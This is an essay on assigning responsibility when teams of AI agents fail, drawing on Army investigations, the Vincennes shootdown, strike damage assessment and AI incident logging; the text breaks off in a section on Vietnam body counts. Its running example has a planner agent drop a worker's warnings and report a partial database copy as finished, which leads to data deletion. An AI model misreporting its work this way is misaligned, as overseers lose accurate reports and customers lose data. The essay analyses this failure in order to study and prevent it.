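# Assigning responsibility in coordinated units of autonomous agents, with the military record as a guide

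## What it means to hold a unit or its members responsible

When several agents act together and something goes wrong, assigning responsibility means working out whose acts led to the result, whether anyone fell short, who has to answer for it and what to change. Lawyers and philosophers have studied this problem in companies, crowds and governments. Armed forces have had to build working procedures for it because soldiers act in units and under orders, often on poor information, and their mistakes can kill people. Software companies now face a version of it with teams of AI agents, which are language models that a program lets act, for instance by running code or sending messages, until they finish a task. Platoons and agent teams are both coordinated units, meaning groups of human or artificial agents that pursue one task with divided roles and shared messages or orders.

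Suppose a company has four AI agents copy 1.2 million customer records from an old database to a new one overnight, then delete the old tables. One agent, the planner, divides the job. The first worker starts copying the records, but a network fault cuts the transfer short and 40,000 are not copied. The worker reports that the copy finished with warnings in the log, but the planner passes on only that it finished. The checker, which has permission to read only the new database, finds no problem with the tables there and approves the copy. With the planner's go-ahead, the second worker deletes the old tables. Now 40,000 customers have no account, and there is no backup because an engineer had turned backups off to speed up the move. The company has to decide whom to correct.

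The second worker is the obvious candidate for responsibility, since it destroyed the data. Its causal contribution, meaning how far its act made a difference to the outcome, is clear because the company would have lost nothing without the deletion. But everyone else contributed too. The customers would still have their accounts if the copy had gone through, if the planner had forwarded the warning and held the deletion, if the checker had compared the two databases, or if the engineer had left the backups on. The company could have broken the sequence at any of these five points, but that doesn't establish whether anyone was at fault at any of them.

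Blame is a judgment that an agent fell short of what it should have done, given what it knew or could have known. The second worker deserves little blame here, because it had a valid order and could not see the log. The first worker could have tried the transfer again, but it did report the warnings. The planner received those warnings and dropped them, so the case against it is the strongest. The checker is harder to judge. If it was told to compare the two databases, it should have reported that it could not, but if it was told only to inspect the new one, it did its job.

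Swain and Pierce write in *The Officer at Work* (2017), a chapter of a handbook for American officers, that a person is responsible for a duty only if he or she has the power and the recognised authority to carry it out. By that test, nobody could hold the checker responsible for a comparison it had no permission to make, and we would look instead at whoever set its permissions.

Accountability is the duty to answer for an outcome and bear its consequences, and it can rest on someone who did not directly cause the outcome. None of the four agents can compensate a customer or lose a job. The company answers to its customers, and a manager within the company answers for the team, even if that manager was asleep all night.

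The correction signal is whatever the company applies to change later behaviour, from a new instruction to a reward or penalty in training. The company need not apply it to whoever is to blame. The easiest repairs here are probably to let the checker read the old database and to stop the second worker from deleting anything until a person confirms. The second repair restricts an agent that did nothing wrong. Retraining the second worker with a penalty because the loss came right after its action would be worse. It would teach the worker to balk at valid orders, and the planner would go on dropping warnings.

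In 2026 a team of agents is usually one or more language models, each running in a loop. A program gives the model its instructions and the messages so far, and the model writes a reply or a request to use a tool. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. The planner and the workers may be copies of one model, with identical weights (the numbers that training sets and that determine how the model responds), and differ only in what the program tells them and lets them do. The company can retrain the weights, but this takes the most effort and alters every copy that uses them, including copies doing unrelated work. A company that rents its model often cannot retrain it. Rewriting an agent's instructions takes minutes. The company can also change the roles so that the checker reads the first worker's log instead of the planner's summary, replace a tool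 with one that halts on a partial copy, or narrow the agents' permissions. A rebuke typed to an agent at the end of a run has no lasting effect unless the program stores it and supplies it next time.

### The commander answers for everything

Armies establish who is accountable before anything goes wrong, through the chain of command. This is the line of commanders, in the United States from the President down, that carries orders down and reports up. The U.S. Army's *Army Command Policy* (2026) says the chain should be simple and direct so that orders arrive quickly and with the least chance of being misread. The rest of the system depends on the regulation's rule that commanders are "responsible for everything their command does or fails to do".

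A commander also delegates portions of responsibility and authority to subordinates and may hold them responsible for their actions, but keeps overall responsibility for what the command does. If a colonel orders a captain to secure a bridge and the captain's company fires on the wrong vehicle, the captain answers for the company and the colonel answers for the battalion that includes it. Delegation does not divide a fixed amount of this responsibility between them, so it makes little sense to ask what percentage the colonel holds.

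Holding a commander accountable under the rule does not imply that the commander caused the event or deserves blame for it. The rule is much broader than command responsibility in the legal sense, which makes superiors liable if they knew or should have known of subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them.

The main difficulty with holding commanders responsible is that they answer for decisions they neither made nor saw, since large forces cannot work unless subordinates decide many things themselves. Swain and Pierce trace the American argument over this through two memoranda that Admiral Ernest King sent in 1941. In the first, he urged senior commanders to free subordinates from restrictive orders. In the second, he reminded subordinates to use their freedom within the higher commander's intentions. Later doctrine called this approach "mission command", in which the superior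 states the aim and leaves much of the method to the people on the spot. The rule is tolerable because commanders control the conditions under which others decide. They set standards, train people, inspect, and can reward or remove people for how they perform. A commander with none of those powers would be in the checker's position.

Galvin (2026), who teaches at the U.S. Army War College, thinks the usual picture of accountability is too one-sided. He argues that a subordinate owes the superior the mission and proper conduct, and the superior owes the subordinate direction, resources and professional development. He contrasts a model in which the commander is accountable for everything with one in which accountability is far more widely distributed, and expects it to be difficult to combine the two in a stable way. He adds that fast rotation weakens accountability in practice, because many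 officers leave before their decisions produce results that someone else then has to live with.

A subordinate who fails for lack of people or equipment may, in the military manner, take the blame and offer no excuse. A reader commenting on Galvin's article worries that the chain of command may then never learn what it needs to know to fix the shortage. In the database case, a manager could likewise accept full responsibility by email and leave the checker still unable to see the old tables. Someone still has to find out what happened, even when it is settled who must answer for it.

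### Four procedures that can follow an engagement

The Army has four main procedures for dealing with an engagement that goes badly, and it can run several of them on the same event.

The lightest way to hold a unit or its members responsible is the after-action review, which the U.S. Army Combined Arms Center's *The Leader's Guide to After-Action Reviews (AAR)* (2013) calls "a guided analysis" of an organisation's performance. The unit's leaders call the review, in training or in combat, and the participants do most of the talking. The aim is learning. In From the Green Notebook's *The Internal AAR* (2026), an Army leader reflecting on a painful evaluation describes the method as identifying what to sustain and what to improve, with no punitive purpose. At the National Training Center, where units fight simulated battles, staff at first delivered reviews as critiques, which did not produce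 the results they wanted, according to The Systems Thinker's *Emergent Learning in Action*. Current doctrine, as the U.S. Army's *TMD publishes training circular to augment FM and ADP 7-0* (2025) summarises it, has a facilitator recount what happened and guide soldiers to discover for themselves how to do the task better. A review can lead to retraining or a change to the unit's standing procedures.

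An after-action review has no standard of proof. The participants compare what they did with the standard for the task and settle on an account they can use. The review also seems to give little protection to what people say. The Army's rules for administrative investigations protect communications with lawyers, clergy, spouses, psychotherapists and victim advocates, but they do not list after-action reviews. As far as those rules go, a soldier's admission in a review that he misread the map can be used as evidence.

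A safety investigation exists only to prevent similar accidents. After an accident such as a helicopter crash, the command concerned or the Army's safety centre appoints investigators, who look for the most likely causes and don't have to prove anyone's fault to a legal standard. To encourage witnesses to be candid, the Army's safety regulation lets these investigators share only non-privileged information with a legal inquiry into the same accident. Both teams may therefore interview the same pilot, but the legal team, which has power over the pilot's career, may never see what the pilot told the safety investigators in confidence.

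An administrative investigation is a formal fact-finding inquiry that gives a commander a documented basis for decisions, which may include discipline. The evidence for each finding must outweigh the evidence against it, a standard called preponderance of the evidence. The Army may use the evidence in administrative action against any individual, including someone who was not a subject of the inquiry when it began.

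A criminal trial, or court-martial, decides guilt and punishment. Witnesses testify under oath, and the rules of evidence are far stricter than in an administrative investigation. Traditionally, a commander with the power to convene a court decided whether a case went forward. Myers (2023), in *Sexual assault prosecutions officially out of the chain of command*, reported that independent military prosecutors now make that decision for a range of serious crimes. Two members of a federal advisory committee, in a piece carried by Global Military Justice Reform (2023), objected that a case could go to trial on probable cause, while conviction required proof beyond a reasonable doubt. They thought the lower standard for sending cases to trial had probably caused the low conviction rate in sexual assault cases.

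The different standards of proof explain results that otherwise look contradictory. If the evidence makes it 70 per cent likely that a lieutenant heard an order to cease fire and ignored it, an administrative investigator could properly find that he did, and a commander could reprimand him for it. A court-martial should still acquit him on the same evidence.

### Inside an Army administrative investigation

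Army Regulation 15-6 sets the rules for these inquiries. The edition in force until June 2025, the U.S. Army's *Procedures for Administrative Investigations and Boards of Officers* (2016), provides for a quick preliminary inquiry to gauge the size of a problem, an administrative investigation by a single officer, and a more formal hearing before a board of officers, where the person under examination can have a lawyer. The single-officer investigation has six stages.

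A commander at any level may order an investigation, but for the gravest events, such as a death or damage of $2 million or more, the power normally lies with a general or flag officer in command or with an officer who can convene a general court-martial. For suspected friendly fire, it lies with the combatant commander. Nobody may appoint an inquiry in which they are likely to be a witness, and a commander whose own policies or decisions are under examination should pass the matter to the next superior. Under the same rules, the engineer who switched off the backups would have to let someone else appoint the inquiry. A written memorandum states the purpose, the scope and the kind of findings the commander wants. The investigating officer must be impartial and must outrank anyone whose conduct may come into question, except in a military emergency. The inconvenience of finding someone senior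 enough does not justify an exception.

The officer then gathers evidence. Courtroom rules of evidence do not apply, so the officer may accept anything that a reasonable person would consider relevant and material, including records whose author never testifies. The officer cannot subpoena civilians, but commanders can order soldiers to appear. Before questioning a soldier suspected of an offence, the officer must inform the soldier of his or her rights. No witness has to answer a self-incriminating question, and the officer may not draw an adverse inference from silence. The officer may not use coerced confessions. Off-the-record remarks can lead the officer to other evidence but cannot support a finding. The officer may help a witness write a statement, provided it stays in the witness's own words, and may direct soldiers not to discuss their testimony with one another until the inquiry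 ends.

The officer uses this material to write findings, which are statements of fact that each cite the supporting evidence. The officer weighs testimony by how the witness behaved, what the witness could have known and how well he or she remembers it, not by the number of witnesses. Where the evidence could reasonably support two accounts, the officer should explain why one is more probable. The officer can also find that the evidence does not establish something. The officer should look beyond individuals to policy, training, resources and leadership whenever these bear on the event. In the database case, that would mean writing at least one finding about permissions.

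Recommendations come next, and they must follow logically from the findings. Under the regulation, each should be feasible, acceptable and suitable. A recommendation is infeasible if the unit lacks the means to carry it out, unacceptable if it is illegal or too risky, and unsuitable if it fails to solve the problem.

A lawyer then reviews the file, if possible someone other than the lawyer who advised the investigator. The reviewing lawyer checks whether the inquiry complied with the law and the appointing memorandum, whether any errors were serious, whether the greater weight of the evidence supports the findings, and whether the recommendations fit the findings. The lawyer can also advise the commander to have more work done.

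The decision usually falls to the commander who ordered the investigation. That commander may approve, reject, change or add to the findings, as long as the result fits the evidence in the report. When considering action against an individual soldier, the commander may also weigh information the investigator didn't have. Before any such action, the soldier must normally get written notice, the supporting evidence and at least ten days to reply. The commander should also follow through on approved recommendations and keep a record of what was done.

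So one person can frame the question, pick the investigator and decide what to conclude from the answer. The conflict-of-interest rule and the legal review limit that power. This arrangement is quick and probably good enough for small matters. It looks weakest when the fault lies in orders or resources from above, since a commander may see no conflict of interest in a decision he or she has never thought of as part of the problem.

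### The 2025 changes

In April 2025, the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered a review of the services' equal opportunity programmes (Vergun, *Hegseth directs review of equal opportunity complaint process*, 2025). The Army went further and changed the rules for all kinds of administrative investigations, as Butch Bracknell noted in an article excerpted in Global Military Justice Reform's *New changes to U.S. Army reg on investigations* (2025).

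The first change came in May, with the U.S. Army's *Army Directive 2025-07 (Standardization of Investigation and Personnel Action Processes)* (2025). It added a definition of "credible evidence" as attributable or corroborated information that would lead a reasonable authority to inquire further. Such information may fall short of a preponderance of the evidence, but it must be more than speculation, and known facts must not clearly contradict it. The directive also defined a "subject" as a person whom credible evidence ties to the event in a way that may lead to discipline, loss of rights or damage to reputation. That person need not be suspected of a crime; failure in a duty is enough. Inspectors general, the Army's internal complaint investigators, must now decide that some credible or actionable evidence supports a complaint before referring it.

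The directive softened one consequence of being under investigation. The Army "flags" the record of a soldier who may face discipline, which blocks promotions and other favourable actions during the inquiry. Commanders with the power to convene a special court-martial can now waive many of these restrictions. They cannot do so for serious crimes that fall to the independent prosecutors, or to let a soldier resign or retire. Task & Purpose reported that soldiers can therefore be promoted, receive awards and move to new assignments while a case is still open.

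A new edition of Army Regulation 15-6 followed on 22 June 2025, according to Bracknell's *The Army's 'New' Investigative Standards Are Not New at All*. Task & Purpose's *Army will look for false accusations, consider 'credibility' in misconduct cases* describes its largest change as a "credibility assessment" that comes before even a preliminary inquiry and can end the matter. The Army does not flag a soldier's record during the assessment. Soldiers who knowingly make false allegations, or repeatedly make frivolous ones, can be punished. An Army official told the outlet that the goal was fewer investigations, with commanders handling everyday friction by other means.

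Former military lawyers disagreed about the effect. Daniel Conway, who defends service members, described drill sergeants facing investigation over trivial complaints from trainees, and a senior sergeant under inquiry who might be of little use to the Army for half a year. Rachel VanLandingham, a former Air Force lawyer, worried about anonymous complaints. Soldiers who fear a vindictive commander will not sign their names, she argued, and ten unsigned complaints about one officer ought to prompt someone to look. The Army official answered that investigators cannot put follow-up questions to an unknown source. Bracknell thought the dispute might be overblown, but accepted that the new wording could discourage complaints with merit. They all argued from experience of cases and had no counts of complaints before and after the change. But the error VanLandingham identified is the more serious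 one. A weak complaint that gets through wastes months of people's time, but the later stages can still throw it out. If the assessment turns away a sound complaint, no investigating officer gathers the evidence that would show the mistake.

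## Reconstructing what happened from incomplete information

Investigators usually begin with an incomplete account. Sometimes nobody saw the event, as when a bomb hits a house and no one outside knows who was in it. Investigators then have to infer what happened from evidence such as the crater, a hospital register or the neighbours' knowledge of who lived there. Sometimes people saw something but did not record it. They have to be interviewed quickly, because a gunner who glimpsed a white cloth will describe it less well in three weeks than he would the same night. Sometimes a record existed but did not reach the people who had to decide. Investigators can often recover it afterwards, and it may make those people look more careless than they were. Witnesses can also misremember, even when they have no reason to distort their account, and it usually takes a separate record to reveal the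 error.

### What the Vincennes recorded and what its crew remembered

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air passenger jet took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Seven minutes later the ship hit the jet with two missiles, killing about 290 people. The crew had mistaken the Airbus for an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them.

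The ship's Aegis combat system, which links its radar to computers and weapons, had recorded on tape the position, speed, altitude and radio identification of every contact second by second. Investigators under Rear Admiral William Fogarty merged this data with logs and testimony from three ships into a single timeline, and underlined the entries that came from the tapes so that readers could tell measurements from recollections. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) shows how far the recollections differed from the measurements. Two of the differences concern the codes that an aircraft's transponder sends in answer to a radio query. Only military aircraft send Mode II codes, but any aircraft can send Mode III.

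| | Ship's recorded data | What crew members reported or recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, to about 12,950 feet when the first missile left | Descending as it approached; several recalled 7,000 to 8,000 feet |
| Speed | About 385 knots at launch | 445 to 450 knots |
| Mode II code | None from this aircraft | 1100, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14s |
| Mode III code | 6760 throughout | 6675, according to several operators |

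The frigate Sides, about 18 miles away, supplied no tapes, but its crew also remembered a climbing aircraft and a Mode III code close to the recorded one. The investigators concluded that the tapes were right and set out to explain the testimony.

Investigators traced the F-14 label to a setting on one console. The operator who identified contacts had aimed his transponder query at Bandar Abbas airport as the airliner took off, and he left it there for almost 90 seconds while the aircraft moved towards the ship. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far along the surface, so a military plane parked at the airport could have answered. The operator saw the military code, attached it to the airliner and announced a possible F-14.

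The altitude reports were harder to explain. By then the petty officer who relayed the tactical picture was certain he was tracking a fighter. He called out falling altitudes whenever the internal voice network was free, and by the end he was yelling. His own display would have shown a steady climb. Fogarty's team thought he might have read out the shrinking distance, which his listeners took for altitude, or might have mixed up the two figures on his screen. Because the tapes and the witnesses disagreed, a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist were called in. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts new data to fit a story he already believes.

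The 7,800 feet that several operators remembered was a real reading, but the airliner passed through that altitude 33 seconds after the first missile struck, as it fell towards the sea. One operator recalled seeing the figure before the launch and told the inquiry, "That, I haven't been able to get out of my mind." The ship's report later that day described the aircraft as approaching at 7,800 feet and descending. An investigator who had only that report and the witnesses would have found that they closely agreed.

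Three other people in the control room supported the petty officer's belief that the aircraft was descending. After reviewing the file, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that they might not have reached that conclusion independently. If they had all heard the same man shouting, their agreement added little evidence that the aircraft was descending.

A later explanation attributes the report of a descending aircraft to a mix-up in track numbers rather than stress. The Vincennes first tracked the airliner as number 4474, and the system then switched it to 4131, the number the Sides was using. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the computer gave 4474 to a US Navy jet elsewhere. When the captain, Will Rogers, asked about 4474, his crew correctly answered that it was descending at 450 knots, but they were describing the wrong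 aircraft. The 1988 timeline is consistent with this account. Two minutes before the launch, an operator called up track 4474 for five seconds, and it was 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots. The investigators ruled out two aircraft sharing the number 4131, but Rogers could still have asked about the airliner by its old number. The cause affects the remedy, because training a crew to handle stress would not stop a computer from reusing track numbers. However, the mix-up does not explain the memory of 7,800 feet, and both errors could have occurred.

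Even this well-recorded event had large gaps. The system did not preserve what the captain and his two senior advisers had called up on their displays, so nobody could establish what they were looking at. Iran held any wreckage and flight recorders. Other information was available in time but did not reach the captain in a form he used. The large screens in front of him could not show altitude, which appeared only on small readouts at each console. One officer stood up and called out that the contact might be a commercial aircraft. The captain raised his hand in acknowledgement, and the engagement continued. Two men aboard the Sides judged it to be a pilgrimage flight and recalled telling an officer, who did not remember hearing it. The captain of the Sides also judged the aircraft to be civilian, but he assumed that the Vincennes crew, with their better radar, knew more than he did, and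 he did not pass his assessment on.

### Hindsight bias and what an agent could have known

Anyone who reads the timeline knows from the first line that the aircraft is an airliner, so every clue seems to point that way. This is hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was because we know it happened. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 by giving people an account of an obscure nineteenth-century war with several possible endings. People he told that a particular ending had occurred rated it as more likely than those he didn't tell, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know.

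Hindsight bias inflates blame by leading people to overestimate what an agent could have known at the time. Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the contact and deciding to fire, and he spent much of that on the gunboats and a jammed gun. Intelligence had warned of an attack around the Fourth of July, and he had been told that an F-14 was approaching and ignoring repeated warnings. Fogarty concluded that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he used, but also wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer data.

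But a sincere belief does not settle whether an agent is responsible, because a quick check might have corrected it. Crowe defended Captain Rogers by saying that "given what was in his mind at the time" he had no other prudent course. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, agreed about Rogers but was more critical of Rogers's adviser on air threats. That officer had a readout directly in front of him showing the altitude rising, but he passed on reports that it was falling without looking at the readout. "I had no reason to doubt them," he said of the men who had reported it. Crist proposed a private, non-punitive letter of censure. Crowe argued against it, partly because the publicity would have made it impossible to keep the letter private, and the defense secretary withdrew it.

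Crist applied the better test, because the adviser could have learned the truth in seconds from a screen that was part of his job, while the captain of a ship in a gunfight has to rely on somebody. The two reviewers also disagreed about causation. Crist thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal", and Crowe thought it unlikely to have been decisive. The tapes could show that the report was false, but not how much weight Rogers gave it.

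An investigator can limit hindsight bias by reconstructing, minute by minute, the information each person had, then asking someone who does not know the outcome what they would have done. This is awkward for a famous shootdown but fairly practical for an ordinary failure in a team of AI agents.

### Battle damage assessment

Most strikes leave no record like the Vincennes tapes. The attacking force makes a battle damage assessment, an estimate of what the attack did. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an illustrated guide from a British group that monitors airstrikes, lists this assessment as the last of six stages in a targeting cycle. Analysts normally begin with physical damage, then ask whether the target still works and how its loss affects the enemy. They often depend on video from the aircraft, which can show a burning truck but not who was under a collapsed roof or who died in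 hospital the next day.

The best way to test a damage assessment is to send people to the site. After NATO's air war over Kosovo in 1999, a US Air Force team searched the province on foot and by helicopter for vehicles that pilots had reported hitting. During the war, the Americans had claimed about 120 tanks, 220 armoured personnel carriers and 450 artillery pieces. The team found 14 tanks, 18 carriers and 20 artillery pieces. A later official review added imagery and other evidence and credited the campaign with 93 tanks, 153 carriers and 389 guns and mortars. The ground count is probably too low, because Serbian forces had time to tow wrecks away before the searchers arrived. The review, however, relied partly on the kinds of evidence that had misled people during the war, when decoys fooled some pilots. Even so, it reduced the tank claims by more than a fifth.

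Missed civilian deaths are usually harder to discover than imagined kills, because a force that believes it harmed nobody has little reason to investigate. Sarah Sewall and Larry Lewis examined civilian casualties in Afghanistan for the US military's Joint Civilian Casualty Study of 2010. Lewis later argued that reviews of aerial video commonly missed civilian casualties that investigators on the ground then confirmed. His comparison covers only cases that somebody investigated, so it can show how often video review misses known harm but not how many cases remain unknown.

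A video review that finds no civilian harm is weak evidence that none occurred if such reviews miss most harmful strikes. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 strikes harm civilians, and that video review detects 10 of those 100 and never raises a false alarm. Of the 990 strikes that appear clean, 90 harmed civilians, so a clean review lowers the probability of harm only from 10 per cent to 9.1 per cent. In general, if a share p of strikes harms civilians and review detects a share d of those, the probability of harm after a clean review is p(1 − d)/(1 − pd). If review detected 30 per cent of harmful strikes, which would still be consistent with Lewis's finding that video commonly misses them, the probability would be 7.2 per cent. Review would have to detect about 90 per cent of them to lower it to roughly 1 per cent.

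The official record in Somalia suggests that detection of civilian deaths can be even lower. After a strike near El Buur in April 2018, US Africa Command announced that it had killed five terrorists and no civilians (The Intercept, 2019). A year later it admitted that the dead included a woman and a child. The Pentagon's inquiry acknowledged both deaths and found that the force had followed standard procedures (Pulitzer Center, 2023). At the time, these were the only civilian deaths the command had accepted from more than a decade of strikes and raids. Airwars counted between 71 and 139 over the same period, and internal documents showed that the command was tracking allegations it did not publicly accept (The Intercept, 2020).

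If Airwars was right, the command had recognised between 1.4 and 2.8 per cent of the deaths. At that detection rate, a clean finding would lower a 10 per cent risk only to between 9.7 and 9.9 per cent. This estimate is rough because the figures count deaths rather than strikes and reflect what the command accepted as well as what it could see. The command also disputed outside findings. When Amnesty International compiled testimony, satellite images, photographs and interviews with medical staff about strikes in one region, an official told Air & Space Forces Magazine in *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* that Amnesty's conclusions were incorrect. Each side had evidence the other lacked, since the command had classified surveillance and Amnesty had accounts from people who had been on the ground.

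Official assessments can come closer to outside counts. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) describes a review, required by Congress, in which the Defense Department accepted that two strikes in Yemen in 2025 had killed more than 140 civilians. To get facts sooner, the Defense Legal Policy Board's *Report of the Subcommittee on Military Justice in Combat Zones* (2013) recommended that, where conditions allow, commanders conduct a simple and prompt inquiry into any civilian casualty case to establish the readily available facts, the likely cause and the extent of US or allied involvement. A quick inquiry will miss things, but it preserves evidence that a thorough investigation six months later may be unable to find.

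### The Airwars comparison in Somalia

In November 2026 Airwars used its own records to examine whether AI had changed the harm from American strikes. The Pentagon's Project Maven uses computer vision to find people and vehicles in drone footage, and the US military introduced it in Somalia in December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) compared the two years before and after that date. *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that alleged US strikes rose from 64 to 153 and the minimum count of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79. The share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians rose from roughly one in seven to more than one in five.

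Most of the increase in deaths came with the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 25 deaths per 64 strikes, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the higher toll per strike accounts for only about 19 of the 54 additional deaths. The rise in the share of harmful strikes is also uncertain, because one in seven of the 64 earlier strikes is only about nine, and a gap of this size could easily arise by chance.

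The comparison makes it hard to argue that Maven visibly reduced harm in Somalia, but it cannot show that Maven increased harm. The Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes there shortly before Maven arrived. It had dropped a requirement of near certainty that no civilian would be hurt and had let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes. Either change could have produced more strikes and more deaths without any AI. To separate the effects, a researcher would need to know which strikes used Maven, and Shabibi notes that this information is classified.

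An AI system's role in an attack can stay hidden for years. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died, and a third, a farm labourer named Barakat, lost an arm. The military rejected his claim that it had harmed civilians and never released the results of a second review. Maven's role became public only in 2026, in a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Anyone who tried to assign responsibility before then would have left out the system that first detected the vehicle.

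The record of US airstrikes in Somalia is becoming less complete. US Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and civilian-harm assessments in 2025, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026), by Dave DeCamp of Antiwar.com. The article's count for 2026 had reached at least 104 strikes by the start of December.

### What an AI team's trace contains

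A team of AI agents looks much easier to investigate, because the program that runs it can save everything that passes between the agents. The saved sequence of messages, actions and tool results is called a trace. In the database example, the trace would contain the first worker's report of a copy with warnings, the planner's shorter message and the checker's approval. An investigator could find the dropped warning in minutes without relying on anyone's memory.

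But a trace also has gaps. It records that the checker approved the new tables but not how many customers the old database held at that moment, and the old tables no longer exist. The engineer switched off the backups in another system, which may keep a separate log or none. Permissions may have changed since the run, so unless the program saved them with each action, an investigator could wrongly conclude that the checker could read the old database during the run.

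A trace may also fail to show what each agent received. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so many programs shorten a long history by dropping older messages or replacing them with a summary. If the trace keeps only the full history, the investigator sees more than the agent did. The investigator could then make the same hindsight error as someone who reads the Vincennes tapes and assumes that the captain saw what was on them. The remedy is to store the exact input to every model call. An investigator can then establish what an agent received far more precisely than anyone could for the captain, though not how the agent interpreted it.

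Interviewing the agent afterwards adds little. Unlike a sailor, who would still have a memory of the event the next day, even if a faulty one, a model has only what the program supplies. If asked why it dropped a warning, it has to infer the reason from the trace. Somebody else could draw the same inference, perhaps with less inclination to produce a tidy story.

### Why a replay may not repeat the run

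Investigators of an AI team can also rerun the episode, which no navy can do. But the replay may differ from the original even if nobody changes anything. Models usually choose each word partly at random, and turning off the randomness does not always make the replay match. In 2025 Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent the same prompt to an open model 1,000 times with random choice disabled and got 80 different answers. The server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the group alters tiny rounding errors in the arithmetic. Occasionally such an error changes which word the model chooses, and everything after that word can change too.

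The surroundings change as well. The vendor may have updated the model, a web page may have changed, and the network fault that cut the transfer short may not recur. When several agents work at once, a message that arrives a second later can reverse the order in which two of them act.

Engineers can reduce the divergence between a replay and the original run by fixing the model version and feeding the agents the stored tool results instead of calling the tools again. The stored results are enough only while the agents make the same requests as before. If the planner makes a new request during the replay, no stored result exists, and someone has to simulate one.

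A single replay therefore cannot settle whether a change would have prevented the failure. Suppose an investigator adds the missing warning to the planner's message, runs the team once, and the second worker does not delete the tables. The warning may have made no difference, since the worker might also leave the tables alone in 12 of 20 unchanged replays. The investigator needs enough runs with and without the change to tell the two rates apart.

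### Audit trails and identifiers for agents

Researchers have recently proposed ways to secure evidence before anything goes wrong. Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan argued in 2025 that investigators of incidents involving AI agents need activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and details of the tools the agent used. They wanted to distinguish between failures that start in the system, failures that start in its circumstances (such as a malicious instruction hidden in a web page), and errors such as misunderstanding a request. A log of the agents' messages alone will often not be enough to tell which of these occurred.

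A log also has to show which agent acted. The model's name doesn't distinguish the planner from the two workers when all three are copies of the same model. Chan and other colleagues proposed in the same year that agents carry identifiers which others can check, and that systems be able to tie an agent's actions to a person or company. Tobin South and colleagues suggested extending the protocols that already let people log in to one website through another, so that an agent would carry a credential showing which agent it is, which user it acts for and what that user has allowed. If the database team had used such credentials, the record of the deletion would show the second worker's identity, the person it was acting for and the permission it used.

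Engineers can make edits to a log detectable by storing in each entry a short digital fingerprint computed from the entry before it. If someone later edits line 40, it no longer matches the fingerprint stored in line 41. This method only detects changes made after an entry is written, not false entries or actions that a program never logged. Someone who controls the whole log could also recompute every later fingerprint to hide an edit, so someone else should keep a copy of the latest one.

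Detailed logs of the database team's inputs would include customers' records, so a company that stored every input forever would create a second copy of the data it was trying to manage. A reasonable compromise is to keep full inputs for a limited time, and to extend that time automatically for any run that ends in a deletion, a payment or another step that is hard to reverse.

### A fixed procedure for human assessors

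Two people can read the same complete trace and reach different judgments because they assess it in different ways. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, tried to reduce that variation by adapting the Army's after-action review. They cite a meta-analysis of 61 studies that found a moderate overall benefit from such reviews, which gave them some reason to expect the method to carry over. In their version, a single person judges an AI agent from outside, whereas the Army's review is a group discussion within the unit.

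The procedure has seven steps. In the first two, a facilitator explains the rules and then the agent's objectives. The next four form a loop that repeats after every three decisions by the agent. The assessor first says what ought to happen in the coming rounds. After watching them, the assessor describes what did happen, then suggests why and notes anything good, bad or interesting on a card. The facilitator shows the agent's own explanation only after this. At the end of each loop, the assessor says whether to let the agent make such decisions and what to change about them. The seventh step is a questionnaire at the end of the session.

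The researchers tried this in two qualitative studies, using an agent that had learned by reinforcement learning to play a custom game in StarCraft II, a strategy game. In the first study, participants thought aloud while working with paper prototypes. The second used interactive software to compare two kinds of explanation. One gave only the value the agent assigned to each possible action, and the other also showed the future game states the agent predicted each action would lead to. Both explanations came from the same agent, so how well it played could not account for any difference between them.

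Participants said the procedure helped them organise their thoughts and reason logically about the agent, and it led them to consider the agent from many perspectives. With the fuller explanation, they could also identify the agent's false predictions by comparing the future it had expected with what then happened. These results are encouraging for a first attempt, but they do not establish how often assessors who follow the steps reach the right conclusion about an agent, or how much more often they do so than assessors using their own methods.

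The order of the questions may be the most useful part. An assessor who has to say what should happen before watching cannot later pretend to have expected the result, so this is an easy way to guard against hindsight bias. The explanations would be harder to carry over to a team of language models. In the game, they came from the search the agent had used to choose its moves, but a language model's written reason for an action is not guaranteed to reflect what produced it. A reviewer of the database team could still borrow the order of the steps by reading the trace only as far as the first worker's warning and writing down what the planner ought to do next before reading on.

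## Getting truthful reports from those involved

Nobody aboard the Vincennes seems to have lied about the airliner, but the people who know most about a failure often have something to lose by describing it accurately. What they say depends on what their superiors will do with it. A mechanic who skipped an inspection may admit it to an engineer who only wants to redesign the checklist, but he has good reason to keep quiet in front of an officer who can end his career. The same pressure exists when nothing has gone wrong, because superiors also use routine reports to decide who is doing well.

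### Body counts in Vietnam

American commanders in Vietnam counted enemy dead as one measure of progress. Askonas (2017), in *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V*, explains why the count became inaccurate. Officers generally held a field command for six or twelve months. Winning support for the government in a rural district took much longer, so the body count was the one figure an officer could reliably raise before his superiors evaluated him. Because he supplied the figure himself, he could raise it by killing more of the enemy, by counting a body twice or by calling a dead farmer a guerrilla.

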